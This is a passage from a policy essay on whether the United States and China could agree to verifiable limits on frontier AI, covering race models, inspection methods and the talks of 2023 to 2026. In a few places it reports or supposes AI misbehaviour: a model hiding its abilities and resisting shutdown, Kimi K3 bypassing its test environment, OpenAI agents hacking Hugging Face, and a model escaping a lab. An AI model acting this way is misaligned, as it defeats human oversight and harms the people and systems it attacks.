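Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, and that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. Their illustrative payoffs partly explain this optimism. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1 to each, and stopping alone is worth 0. (The printed table gives the 2 to the side that stops, which contradicts the text and is presumably a mistake.) With these values, a government needs to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will stop, compared with 80 percent in the earlier example where q was 20 percent. They make stopping alone only slightly worse than a mutual race, although their own assumption of a decisive military advantage suggests that it would be far worse.

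They also describe a case in which shared danger is not enough for an agreement. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control will build, even though it knows it is risking human survival. By the same reasoning, an agreement would have to reduce the risk from China to below 10 percent before the United States would stop.

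The danger of a seizure of power may also affect China differently. Katzke and Futerman present it as a threat to American democracy. A party that already rules without elections may see concentrating power in its own hands as a benefit, although its leader could still fear the officers or engineers who ran the system.

Both models describe a single decision, but governments can watch each other and change course. In repeated games, the threat of later retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would end the game, which weakens the threat as AGI approaches. Cooperation is easiest when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings large benefits in the meantime, but that is also when the danger looks most hypothetical.

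*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible once the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research. The firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on expectations. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

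Secrecy has opposite effects in these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams become more reckless when they know a rival's skill. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because teams in the first model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. Two governments under an agreement could respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to whether inspection would help. Armstrong and colleagues' warning still applies if inspections reveal how close a rival is and the agreement then collapses.

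### Fear of the rival

Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers of a race into defeat, war and loss of control. They quote a warning that the old slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in a new form, with officials accepting "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the example above, such officials would rate defeat as bad as catastrophe, or worse.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that fear of a rival's superintelligence would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to risk nuclear war over a data centre, although they might if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But this disbelief also makes leaders careless about losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues therefore worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one before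 its leaders take the shared danger seriously.

A government could try to make defeat less frightening to its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. This would restrain how the United States uses its advantage without limiting its AI capability. It could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, build respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems, or change who may authorise their use.

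Patell and Guest give two reasons a rival might doubt such promises. A country that becomes overwhelmingly powerful may no longer care about the consequences that used to restrain it, and its intentions may change when its leaders do. They think a rival probably can't be completely reassured if it is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. A rival that is unsure about these points may need only enough reassurance to keep it from doing something desperate.

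Suppose reassurance raises the value of defeat from −50 to −10. If q is 20 percent, a government needs 57 percent confidence that its rival will stop, down from 80 percent. But reassurance also weakens deterrence, as does the assurance that Brundage and Werner propose. If q is 5 percent, the chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 11 to 32 percent. Reassurance therefore helps most when both sides want to stop and mainly fear being deceived. If one side is looking for a chance to cheat, reassurance needs to come with better inspection.

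### How two governments might come to agree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. Their evidence consists largely of open letters, American opinion polls and new Western safety institutes, which show little about what China's leaders believe. Two of the group work at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute.

Evidence can bring two governments closer only if both trust it. Suppose they put the chance that superintelligence would escape control at 2 and 20 percent, and a test then shows an advanced model hiding its abilities and resisting shutdown. If both consider this result five times as likely when that danger is real as when it isn't, their estimates rise to about 9 and 56 percent. The first government is then almost afraid enough to comply without inspection. But if it suspects that its rival staged the test, and considers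 the result only 1.2 times as likely when the danger is real, its estimate rises to just 2.4 percent.

Each side has reason to suspect the other's warnings about AI, since the country that is ahead might exaggerate the danger to discourage its rival, and the country that is behind might do so to slow the leader down. The most useful evidence would therefore be a result that each side could reproduce on its own models. A British institute's report that Kimi K3 bypassed its test environment is informative, but Chinese officials would have more reason to believe it if a Chinese laboratory had found the same thing.

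Admissions that hurt the party making them are more credible than warnings about someone else. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from August 2026, including one by OpenAI, that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A Chinese developer that published a similar account of its own model would give Washington better evidence of Chinese concern than another speech about keeping AI under control.

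Incidents like these may not persuade officials, who may again see only faults for engineers to fix. Good behaviour in tests could also mislead them. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success could make governments complacent, much as the absence of nuclear war has made people trust deterrence. A serious loss of control is the evidence most likely to convince everyone, but it might come too late to help.

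Each government also needs to know what the other believes. Abraham and colleagues call for common knowledge of the risks, meaning that both sides know of the danger, know that the other knows, and so on. If each leader were briefed in secret, both could be frightened yet convinced that the other was not. Joint tests would help more, because engineers from each country could see how the others reacted to the same result.

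Small sacrifices could also help. Although a government can't safely stop alone, it can delay one training run or share useful safety research without giving up much. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This benefited the United States too, because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go off by accident. Sharing methods for controlling AI would likewise reduce the risk of a rival's accident, and it would signal a wish to avoid a race.

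Better evidence could also persuade both governments that the danger is small. If safety research lowered their estimates to 1 percent, the chance of detection would have to be about 18 percent to keep each from cheating. An agreement that had relied on fear of AI would then need inspectors, and the governments might find it harder to agree on inspection once they were less afraid.

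## Whether the promise could be checked and would be kept

An agreement that depends on inspection requires each government to open its data centres to a rival, and what the inspectors learn there may itself endanger the government being inspected. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason arms control usually fails. Inspectors would also have more to discover in a country whose government hides more than most from its own people.

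### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman think the common explanation for why states don't limit their weapons, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a government that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect. But an inspector who checks a military base for forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. In each period, a secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth T more to the cheat than being punished. The agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race, and S is the most that the monitor can offer out of that saving as a reward for compliance. Let τ be the chance that the monitor notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. If later payoffs count as much as present ones, the other state complies when

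[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λT − k.

The left side is the reward the government expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose that S is 20, T is 60 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the monitor needs at least a 17 percent chance of noticing it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the monitor needs at least a 44 percent chance. Faster progress in AI would also raise the chance of detection the monitor needs, so inspection that was good enough one year could be too weak the next.

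So far this resembles the detection thresholds in the previous section, but Coe and Vaynman add an upper limit on how much inspections can reveal. A state will refuse inspections that reveal so much that the monitor would do better by attacking or out-arming it than by keeping the agreement. If the state can safely allow inspections with at most a 30 percent chance of detection, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second.

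The history of arms control fits this fairly well. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspections partly because it did not want anyone to know that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied, in Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

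Better inspection methods can reduce the conflict between checking and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones. An AI treaty would need a similar method for data centres.

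### Technology with many uses

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, and asks which make this problem worst. The answer depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and partly on how widely armies and businesses use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but reactors and enrichment plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so governments could let inspectors in at modest risk. Military and civilian uses of satellites are also hard to tell apart, and armies and companies use satellites in many ways. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in the 1980s.

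They place AI in the dead zone and expect the challenges of controlling it to be insurmountable. But their argument is about limits on military AI, and a cap on all large training runs would spare inspectors from sorting military models from civilian ones. Inspectors would still see many secrets, because a large data centre may serve banks, hospitals, the police and the army at the same time. Governments could reduce this risk by moving frontier training into separate buildings used for nothing else, which would make AI more like nuclear power. China's plan to link its data centres and send work to whichever has spare capacity would make this separation harder.

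Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how they use AI, for example by agreeing not to use it in certain attacks. Other governments can see an attack without inspecting the system behind it, but only after the damage is done, which may be too late if a system has escaped control.

### Why a closed government has more to fear

A rival can learn a lot about an open country from its newspapers, courts and company reports. It learns less about a closed one, so it needs more inspections. Each inspection also reveals more, because so much else is secret. Coe and Vaynman mention that such a government would rather hide the condition of the economy, corruption, and dissent within the army or bureaucracy from its enemies at home and abroad.

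Their best example is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The office that concealed the programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's safety, and some of the buildings inspectors wanted to search were palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and that belief helped cause the war of 2003.

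China's leaders are far more secure than Saddam was, but foreign inspectors in a Chinese data centre might come across police surveillance systems, instructions to censors or work for the army. They could also learn how short of chips the country was. If Beijing thought Washington wanted to bring down the party, it might refuse inspections even while obeying the limit. The assurance about the party's survival that Brundage and Werner propose would therefore help here too, but it would have to cover how inspectors used the information they collected.

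An international inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a country was complying. But Beijing would have to believe that the inspectors were not also working for American intelligence, and it has reason to doubt this because some UN weapons inspectors in Iraq were.

To give Washington as much confidence as Beijing already has, China would need to admit more inspectors than it sent. Beijing can learn about American AI development from frequent company leaks, and from planning disputes and press reports about data centres. Chinese negotiators would probably find the imbalance humiliating, even though the extra inspectors would only make up for secrecy their own government chose.

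### Which autocrats keep their word

Military disputes from 1946 to 1999 suggest that threats from single-party regimes are about as believable as threats from democracies, and that threats from personal rulers are less so. After adjusting for relative power and other differences, a country threatened by a democracy or a single-party regime had about a 27 percent chance of resisting with force or a threat of its own, compared with 48 percent when the threat came from a personal ruler. Political scientists long assumed that elected leaders make more believable threats and promises because voters can punish them for backing down. Single-party leaders probably face a similar risk, because senior party officials can remove a leader who embarrasses the country. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the secret police's support. A personal ruler controls the police himself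 and can arrest plotters before they act.

Monarchies in which the ruling family shares out the main offices did about as well as democracies. That is encouraging for agreements with the Gulf states, although Saudi Arabia's crown prince has since concentrated power in his own hands. Single-party regimes also tend to cooperate more with other countries than personal or military regimes. This comparison favors China only if other party leaders could still remove Xi, and outsiders have little reason to think they could.

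The Chinese public may also care about broken promises. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) describes survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which the government drew disapproval for empty threats and commitments. But people can't disapprove of a secret training run if censors keep it out of the news, and the few officials who knew of it would probably have approved it.

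Dictators also keep some treaties because the treaties help them stay in power. *Cooperative Autocracies* (Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2018) studied investment treaties, under which a government promises not to seize foreigners' assets. Such a promise reassures investors more when it comes from a dictator, whom no independent court would otherwise restrain. The study found that signing extended leaders' time in office more in autocracies than in democracies. Autocracies also signed these treaties more readily and seemed to comply with them better.

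Hollyer and Rosendorff argue that dictators join the UN Convention against Torture to show their opponents that they will do anything to stay in office. A ruler who signs it and goes on torturing risks prosecution if he ever falls. In their model, the governments that torture most are the most likely to sign. A ruler who broke an AI treaty would have no such reason to reveal it, since he would gain most while nobody knew. In both studies, a ruler's own survival explains which promises he keeps and which he breaks. He would therefore be most likely to keep an AI treaty if he thought that breaking it endangered him personally.

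Who was in charge would also matter. Goldfien argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks have an advantage as peacemakers in democracies because voters trust them not to give too much away. An autocrat has less need to persuade voters, so a dove who wants an agreement should be more successful. Mikhail Gorbachev is the obvious example. Soviet generals had resisted inspections for decades, but the leadership decided in the mid-1980s that much of their secrecy protected incompetence rather than military strength. A Chinese leader who feared AI could presumably overrule his generals in the same way, though his successor could reverse the decision just as easily.

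### Five promises

Past promises by authoritarian governments differ in why the government made them, what it had to give up to keep them, and whether outsiders could see a breach. Germany only partly fits this group, because it was a democracy until 1933 and the Allies had imposed the limits on it.

| Promise | Motive | Cost of compliance | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
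| German disarmament, 1919 | Allied force | Very high | Largely, while inspectors stayed | Secret evasion, then open rearmament |
| Soviet renunciation of biological weapons, 1972 | Diplomatic standing | High, in the army's view | Hardly | Huge secret programme |
| Chinese moratorium on nuclear tests, 1996 | Reputation; the other main powers had stopped | Moderate | Yes, except for very small tests | Mostly kept; one disputed accusation |
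| Chinese ban on gene-edited babies, after 2018 | Scandal at home and abroad | Low | Rarely | Stricter laws, no known repeat |
| Chinese ban on CFC-11, by 2010 | Reputation; a shared danger | Low for the state, higher for small firms | Yes, from air samples | Illegal production, then enforcement |

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks and military aircraft. Coe and Vaynman report that even the French, who were inclined to be strict, admitted that Allied supervision worked. But from the mid-1920s German pilots and tank crews trained secretly in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. The inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler announced an air force and conscription in 1935. As Dodge and Hochberg rightly note, the Allies did little about what they knew. Still, the German case is a stronger argument against ending inspections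 early than against inspecting at all. It also shows that a government that cheats may move the forbidden work abroad, as an AI laboratory could by renting chips in a country outside the treaty.

The Soviet case is worse for supporters of an AI agreement. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections. The United States had already given up such weapons on its own, but Soviet leaders expanded their programme, hiding much of it in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Some of these leaders apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

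This single-party regime broke a promise about a danger to everyone, including its own citizens. The danger did not restrain its leaders because they thought they could control the germs, much as a government might think it could control a superintelligence. They also had little fear of discovery, since the equipment for growing anthrax looks like the equipment for making vaccines.

China's record on nuclear testing is more encouraging, within limits. It carried out its last announced nuclear test in July 1996 and signed a treaty banning all tests that September, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China had tested about 45 times and the United States more than 1,000, so the ban preserved an American advantage in test data. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations can detect all but very small explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of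 secretly conducting a low-yield test, the kind hardest to detect, in June 2020. China denied it.

China has been much less willing to limit the number of its weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November, without a timetable, but did not mention negotiations on a treaty to reduce their arsenals. China has always rejected such three-way talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. A test ban applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a limit on warheads could formally commit China to having fewer than the other two. This fits Salib's prediction that China will reject permanent second place in AI. Vaynman and Volpe similarly think China will avoid arms control until it has caught up.

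The gene-editing case shows how quickly Beijing can act when a limit doesn't require it to give up a major economic or military advantage. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. Official guidelines already forbade this but carried no serious penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China soon made implanting edited embryos a crime. But the authorities learned of the experiment largely because He Jiankui wanted to be famous, and a laboratory that secretly broke a limit on AI training would not announce it.

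CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. China had promised to end production by 2010, but scientists noticed that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, they traced much of the excess to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, where annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes after 2012. Small factories were using the gas because it was cheap. Beijing tightened inspections, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back sharply. This is the most hopeful of the five cases because outsiders found a breach without entering China and the government then corrected it.

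Limiting frontier AI would be a far greater sacrifice for Beijing than giving up CFC-11 or gene-edited babies. A violation would be easier to detect than a biological weapons laboratory but harder to detect than a large nuclear test. None of the cases with a good result combined a large sacrifice with patchy detection. But hostility between the parties is less of an obstacle than it seems, because states have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

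### What a treaty would limit

MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that shows what inspectors might have to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research into better algorithms. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could verify compliance independently.

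These limits would require China to stop some of the work its laboratories already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the maximum. The trillion-parameter model in the first section would use 120 times the maximum.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. At the working speed assumed in the first section, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but a hundred clusters of that size could do it in about 18 days if they worked together without losing any efficiency. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well developers can train one model across many places.

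### How inspectors would check it

Checking the promise would start with finding the AI chips. Governments would declare their stocks, and inspectors would compare these declarations with sales records and count the chips on site. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, since a cheat could spread a training run over many ordinary-looking buildings. Tracking is weakest for chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no paperwork, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a treaty might hoard chips before it starts.

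Inspectors then have to make sure the chips stay where they are. Security cameras and repeated visits can do this with existing technology. A less intrusive method is to have each chip report its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and if the owner extracts that key, another machine can answer in the chip's place. Most chips now in use would need extra hardware for this, and Chinese operators might suspect that American-designed hardware did more than report locations.

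The third task is to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could record every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in a building that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. On the same assumptions as before, a forbidden run needs about 700,000 hours of work by one H100. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so inspectors would have to account for about 90 percent of them. If a cheat spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of that year's chip-hours.

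Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous quantities of data after each batch, while a trained model answering a question sends out only a small amount of text. A data centre could give 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, so they could run an existing model but not join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods. It needs only small changes to existing technology and would not show inspectors any code, though they would still need access to the building.

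Another proposal is to enclose each chip with a secure processor that checks the chip's work and destroys itself if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in late 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. But Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations, and would have to withstand attack by a state. If inspectors had no method they trusted, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the other side confirm it. That would be easy to check but would also stop hospitals and factories from using the models they already had.

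Intelligence agencies would look for whatever a government had not declared. Satellite images show new buildings and cooling equipment, and power lines and purchase records can reveal a large data centre. These methods already exist and do not need the host government's consent. They work best on large sites and least well on small ones, such as a few hundred chips in an army basement. Barnett expects military sites to be a particular problem because a government may refuse to open them even if they contain no AI chips.

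Finally, inspectors could talk to people. Few researchers are capable of advancing frontier AI, so a secret project would struggle to recruit them without anybody noticing. Regular interviews and protection for whistleblowers could reveal things that cameras can't record. This method depends on openness more than any other does. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project could go to prison, and China has no free press to publish the story. In such a country, whistleblowers usually have to defect. Defectors exposed both the Soviet biological weapons programme and much of Iraq's, but only after those programmes had run for years.

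Inspectors could therefore start counting and watching chips now if governments let them in, but they have no tested way to check what the chips are running without seeing secrets. A closed government could choose to accept that intrusion until better tools exist. Scher and Thiergart, who like Barnett work at MIRI, think physical access can often make up for missing technology. They have an interest in showing that a halt is possible, although they are candid about how much remains to be built.

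### What inspection cannot undo

Timing matters more for AI than for missiles, because inspectors can watch someone destroy a missile, but nobody can prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Barnett points out that the parameters of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training a dangerous model may have taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. A government could obey a treaty for five years and still have a copy of whatever it trained the day before the treaty took effect.

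Better algorithms could also quickly weaken a fixed limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a training run of 10^24 operations would, after three years, match one that needs 27 times as many operations today. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research as well as training. Research is much harder to inspect than a data center, and interviews with human researchers would be nearly useless if AI systems could do the research themselves.

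China could leave the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman regard this as less dangerous than secret cheating because the other side knows at once and can respond. This gives the United States some reassurance if China would still need many months to build a more powerful model, but much less if China already has one stored on a drive.

### Cheating that Beijing did not order

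Chinese leaders might intend to keep a promise but fail to enforce it within China. Local officials carry out much of the country's regulation, and their promotions depend partly on delivering growth and investment. During the campaign against smog from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution, disabled monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect local factories. Compliance improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

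An AI laboratory could get the same kind of protection. Officials in Anhui province are proud of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and those in Guizhou have staked much of their province's development on data centres. They could leave chips out of a declaration, warn a company before an inspection or accept paperwork they knew to be false. The company could split a large training run into several parts, each below the limit, and combine the results later. It might also buy smuggled chips that appear in no records. National regulators might not object, since they answer to leaders who want Chinese companies to succeed.

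Western proposals often rely on independent regulators to prevent this. China is unlikely to create them, but it may not need them. International inspectors already visit some of China's civilian nuclear facilities and work with Chinese agencies that are firmly under party control. Central inspection teams could do the same for AI, and party committees inside technology companies could report to Beijing on what the companies were training. Foreign inspectors might also help the leadership by telling it things that provincial officials would not.

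How hard this would be depends on the limit. Only a handful of Chinese companies can carry out the largest training runs, and Beijing could watch them closely. If the treaty applied to every cluster of more than 16 chips, Beijing would have to police universities, start-ups and half-empty data centres across the country, which would be much more like finding illegal foam factories.

An American analyst who discovered a hidden cluster in Guizhou could not easily tell whether Beijing had ordered it, tolerated it or known nothing about it. Blaming local officials would not prove Beijing's innocence, because a leadership that was cheating would blame them too. The best evidence would be what Beijing did after Washington told it about the cluster, as it was with the gas CFC-11. But the scientists who traced CFC-11 could publish their measurements without losing the ability to repeat them. If the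 United States had learned of the cluster from a spy or an intercepted message, giving Beijing enough detail to act might also show it how to hide the next one.

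## What the talks of 2023 to 2026 produced

By early December 2026, the leaders of the United States and China had met three times since May and discussed AI each time, but their countries had not agreed on any AI limit that inspectors could check. The promises made at these and earlier meetings are a test of the three answers.

A Chinese government determined to keep its strategic freedom would probably sign only agreements that leave its AI programme unchanged. One that feared losing power to its own AI would probably propose a mutual limit on training at some point, or at least ask whether Washington would accept one. One that restrains itself only in part would probably agree to talks, to warnings about accidents and perhaps to a ban on a few very dangerous uses. The first and third governments would conduct much the same diplomacy, so it is hard to tell from the talks which of them China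 has.

None of the promises in the table is a treaty, and none limits how capable AI may become.

| Meeting | Promise | Binding? | Can outsiders check it? | Freedom of action given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Cooperation on identifying the risks of frontier AI | No | Hardly | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No | Very little |
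| Beijing, May 2026 | Government talks on AI | No | Yes, if the governments announce them | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | No | Meetings, yes; withheld warnings, no | Some secrecy, if anyone uses the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US treasury secretary | No published text | No | Depends on what it means |

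### Bletchley and Lima

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed problems of control among the reasons. China had signed this warning about loss of control more than two years before Xi's July 2026 speech.

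The signatories promised only to study the risks together and to make whatever policies suited their own circumstances. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. China did not join this agreement, but Britain had planned that day for like-minded countries, so China's absence does not show that it refused.

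China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, which the United States signed. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement.

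Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States had made the same promise in 2022, together with Britain and France, so the agreement changed China's position more than the American one.

Xi had a good reason of his own to agree. He commands the armed forces as head of the party's military commission, and a machine that could launch missiles without him would weaken his authority. Tegmark's argument that autocrats want to stay in control applies here, but it supports only a limit on how AI is used. As far as is known, China gave up nothing it wanted, and the United States cannot inspect the Chinese command system to check whether China has kept the promise.

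### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments' accounts of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 differed on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and the reopening of the Chinese market to American beef. It does not mention AI, although the two countries reportedly agreed to cooperate on "AI guardrails". The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said two days later that the leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

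Omissions like this are common. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the White House also reported agreements on Iranian and North Korean nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not confirm. Both governments confirmed the AI dialogue when they announced it in September.

*Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Beijing's broader aims in May as extending the trade truce, heading off new tariffs and export controls, and gaining time and strategic space. A government with those aims would agree to talk about AI whether or not it was worried about AI.

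### Washington, September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. At these meetings, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for a channel for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents.

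Each government then published its own list of results, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. The two entries on AI are nearly identical, and both announce a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. But the Americans wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wrote "in November 2026".

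The two governments' accounts also differ on what they agreed to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" or "SI". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement.

Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability. Trump's remark in November that superintelligence "may be too super" is also weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because he may have been talking about AI of any kind.

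Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement gave little detail. The two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so the memorandum was also still only planned. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive and thought regular contact between officials could make the relationship more stable than personal diplomacy between two leaders.

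### Whether the dialogue met and the channel works

There is no good public evidence that the dialogue met in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched the dialogue. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, so he may have meant only that the countries had set them up. Officials could have met privately, or either government could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

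The channel also seems to exist mainly on paper. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Berkowitz could not tell which incidents would be serious enough to report. Neither government is known to have used the channel.

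A working channel could still prevent a disaster. If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory and began attacking American networks, a quick call from Beijing might persuade Washington that this was an accident. But by calling, Beijing would also reveal what the laboratory had been building and how its safeguards had failed. China's leaders would first have to learn of the accident from people with good reason to hide it.

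Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, American and Soviet leaders used the hotline they had opened in 1963 to avoid misunderstanding each other's naval movements. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would be better evidence of Chinese restraint if Beijing used it to report a failure that Washington had not yet noticed.

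### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. Xinhua does not mention military AI in its account.

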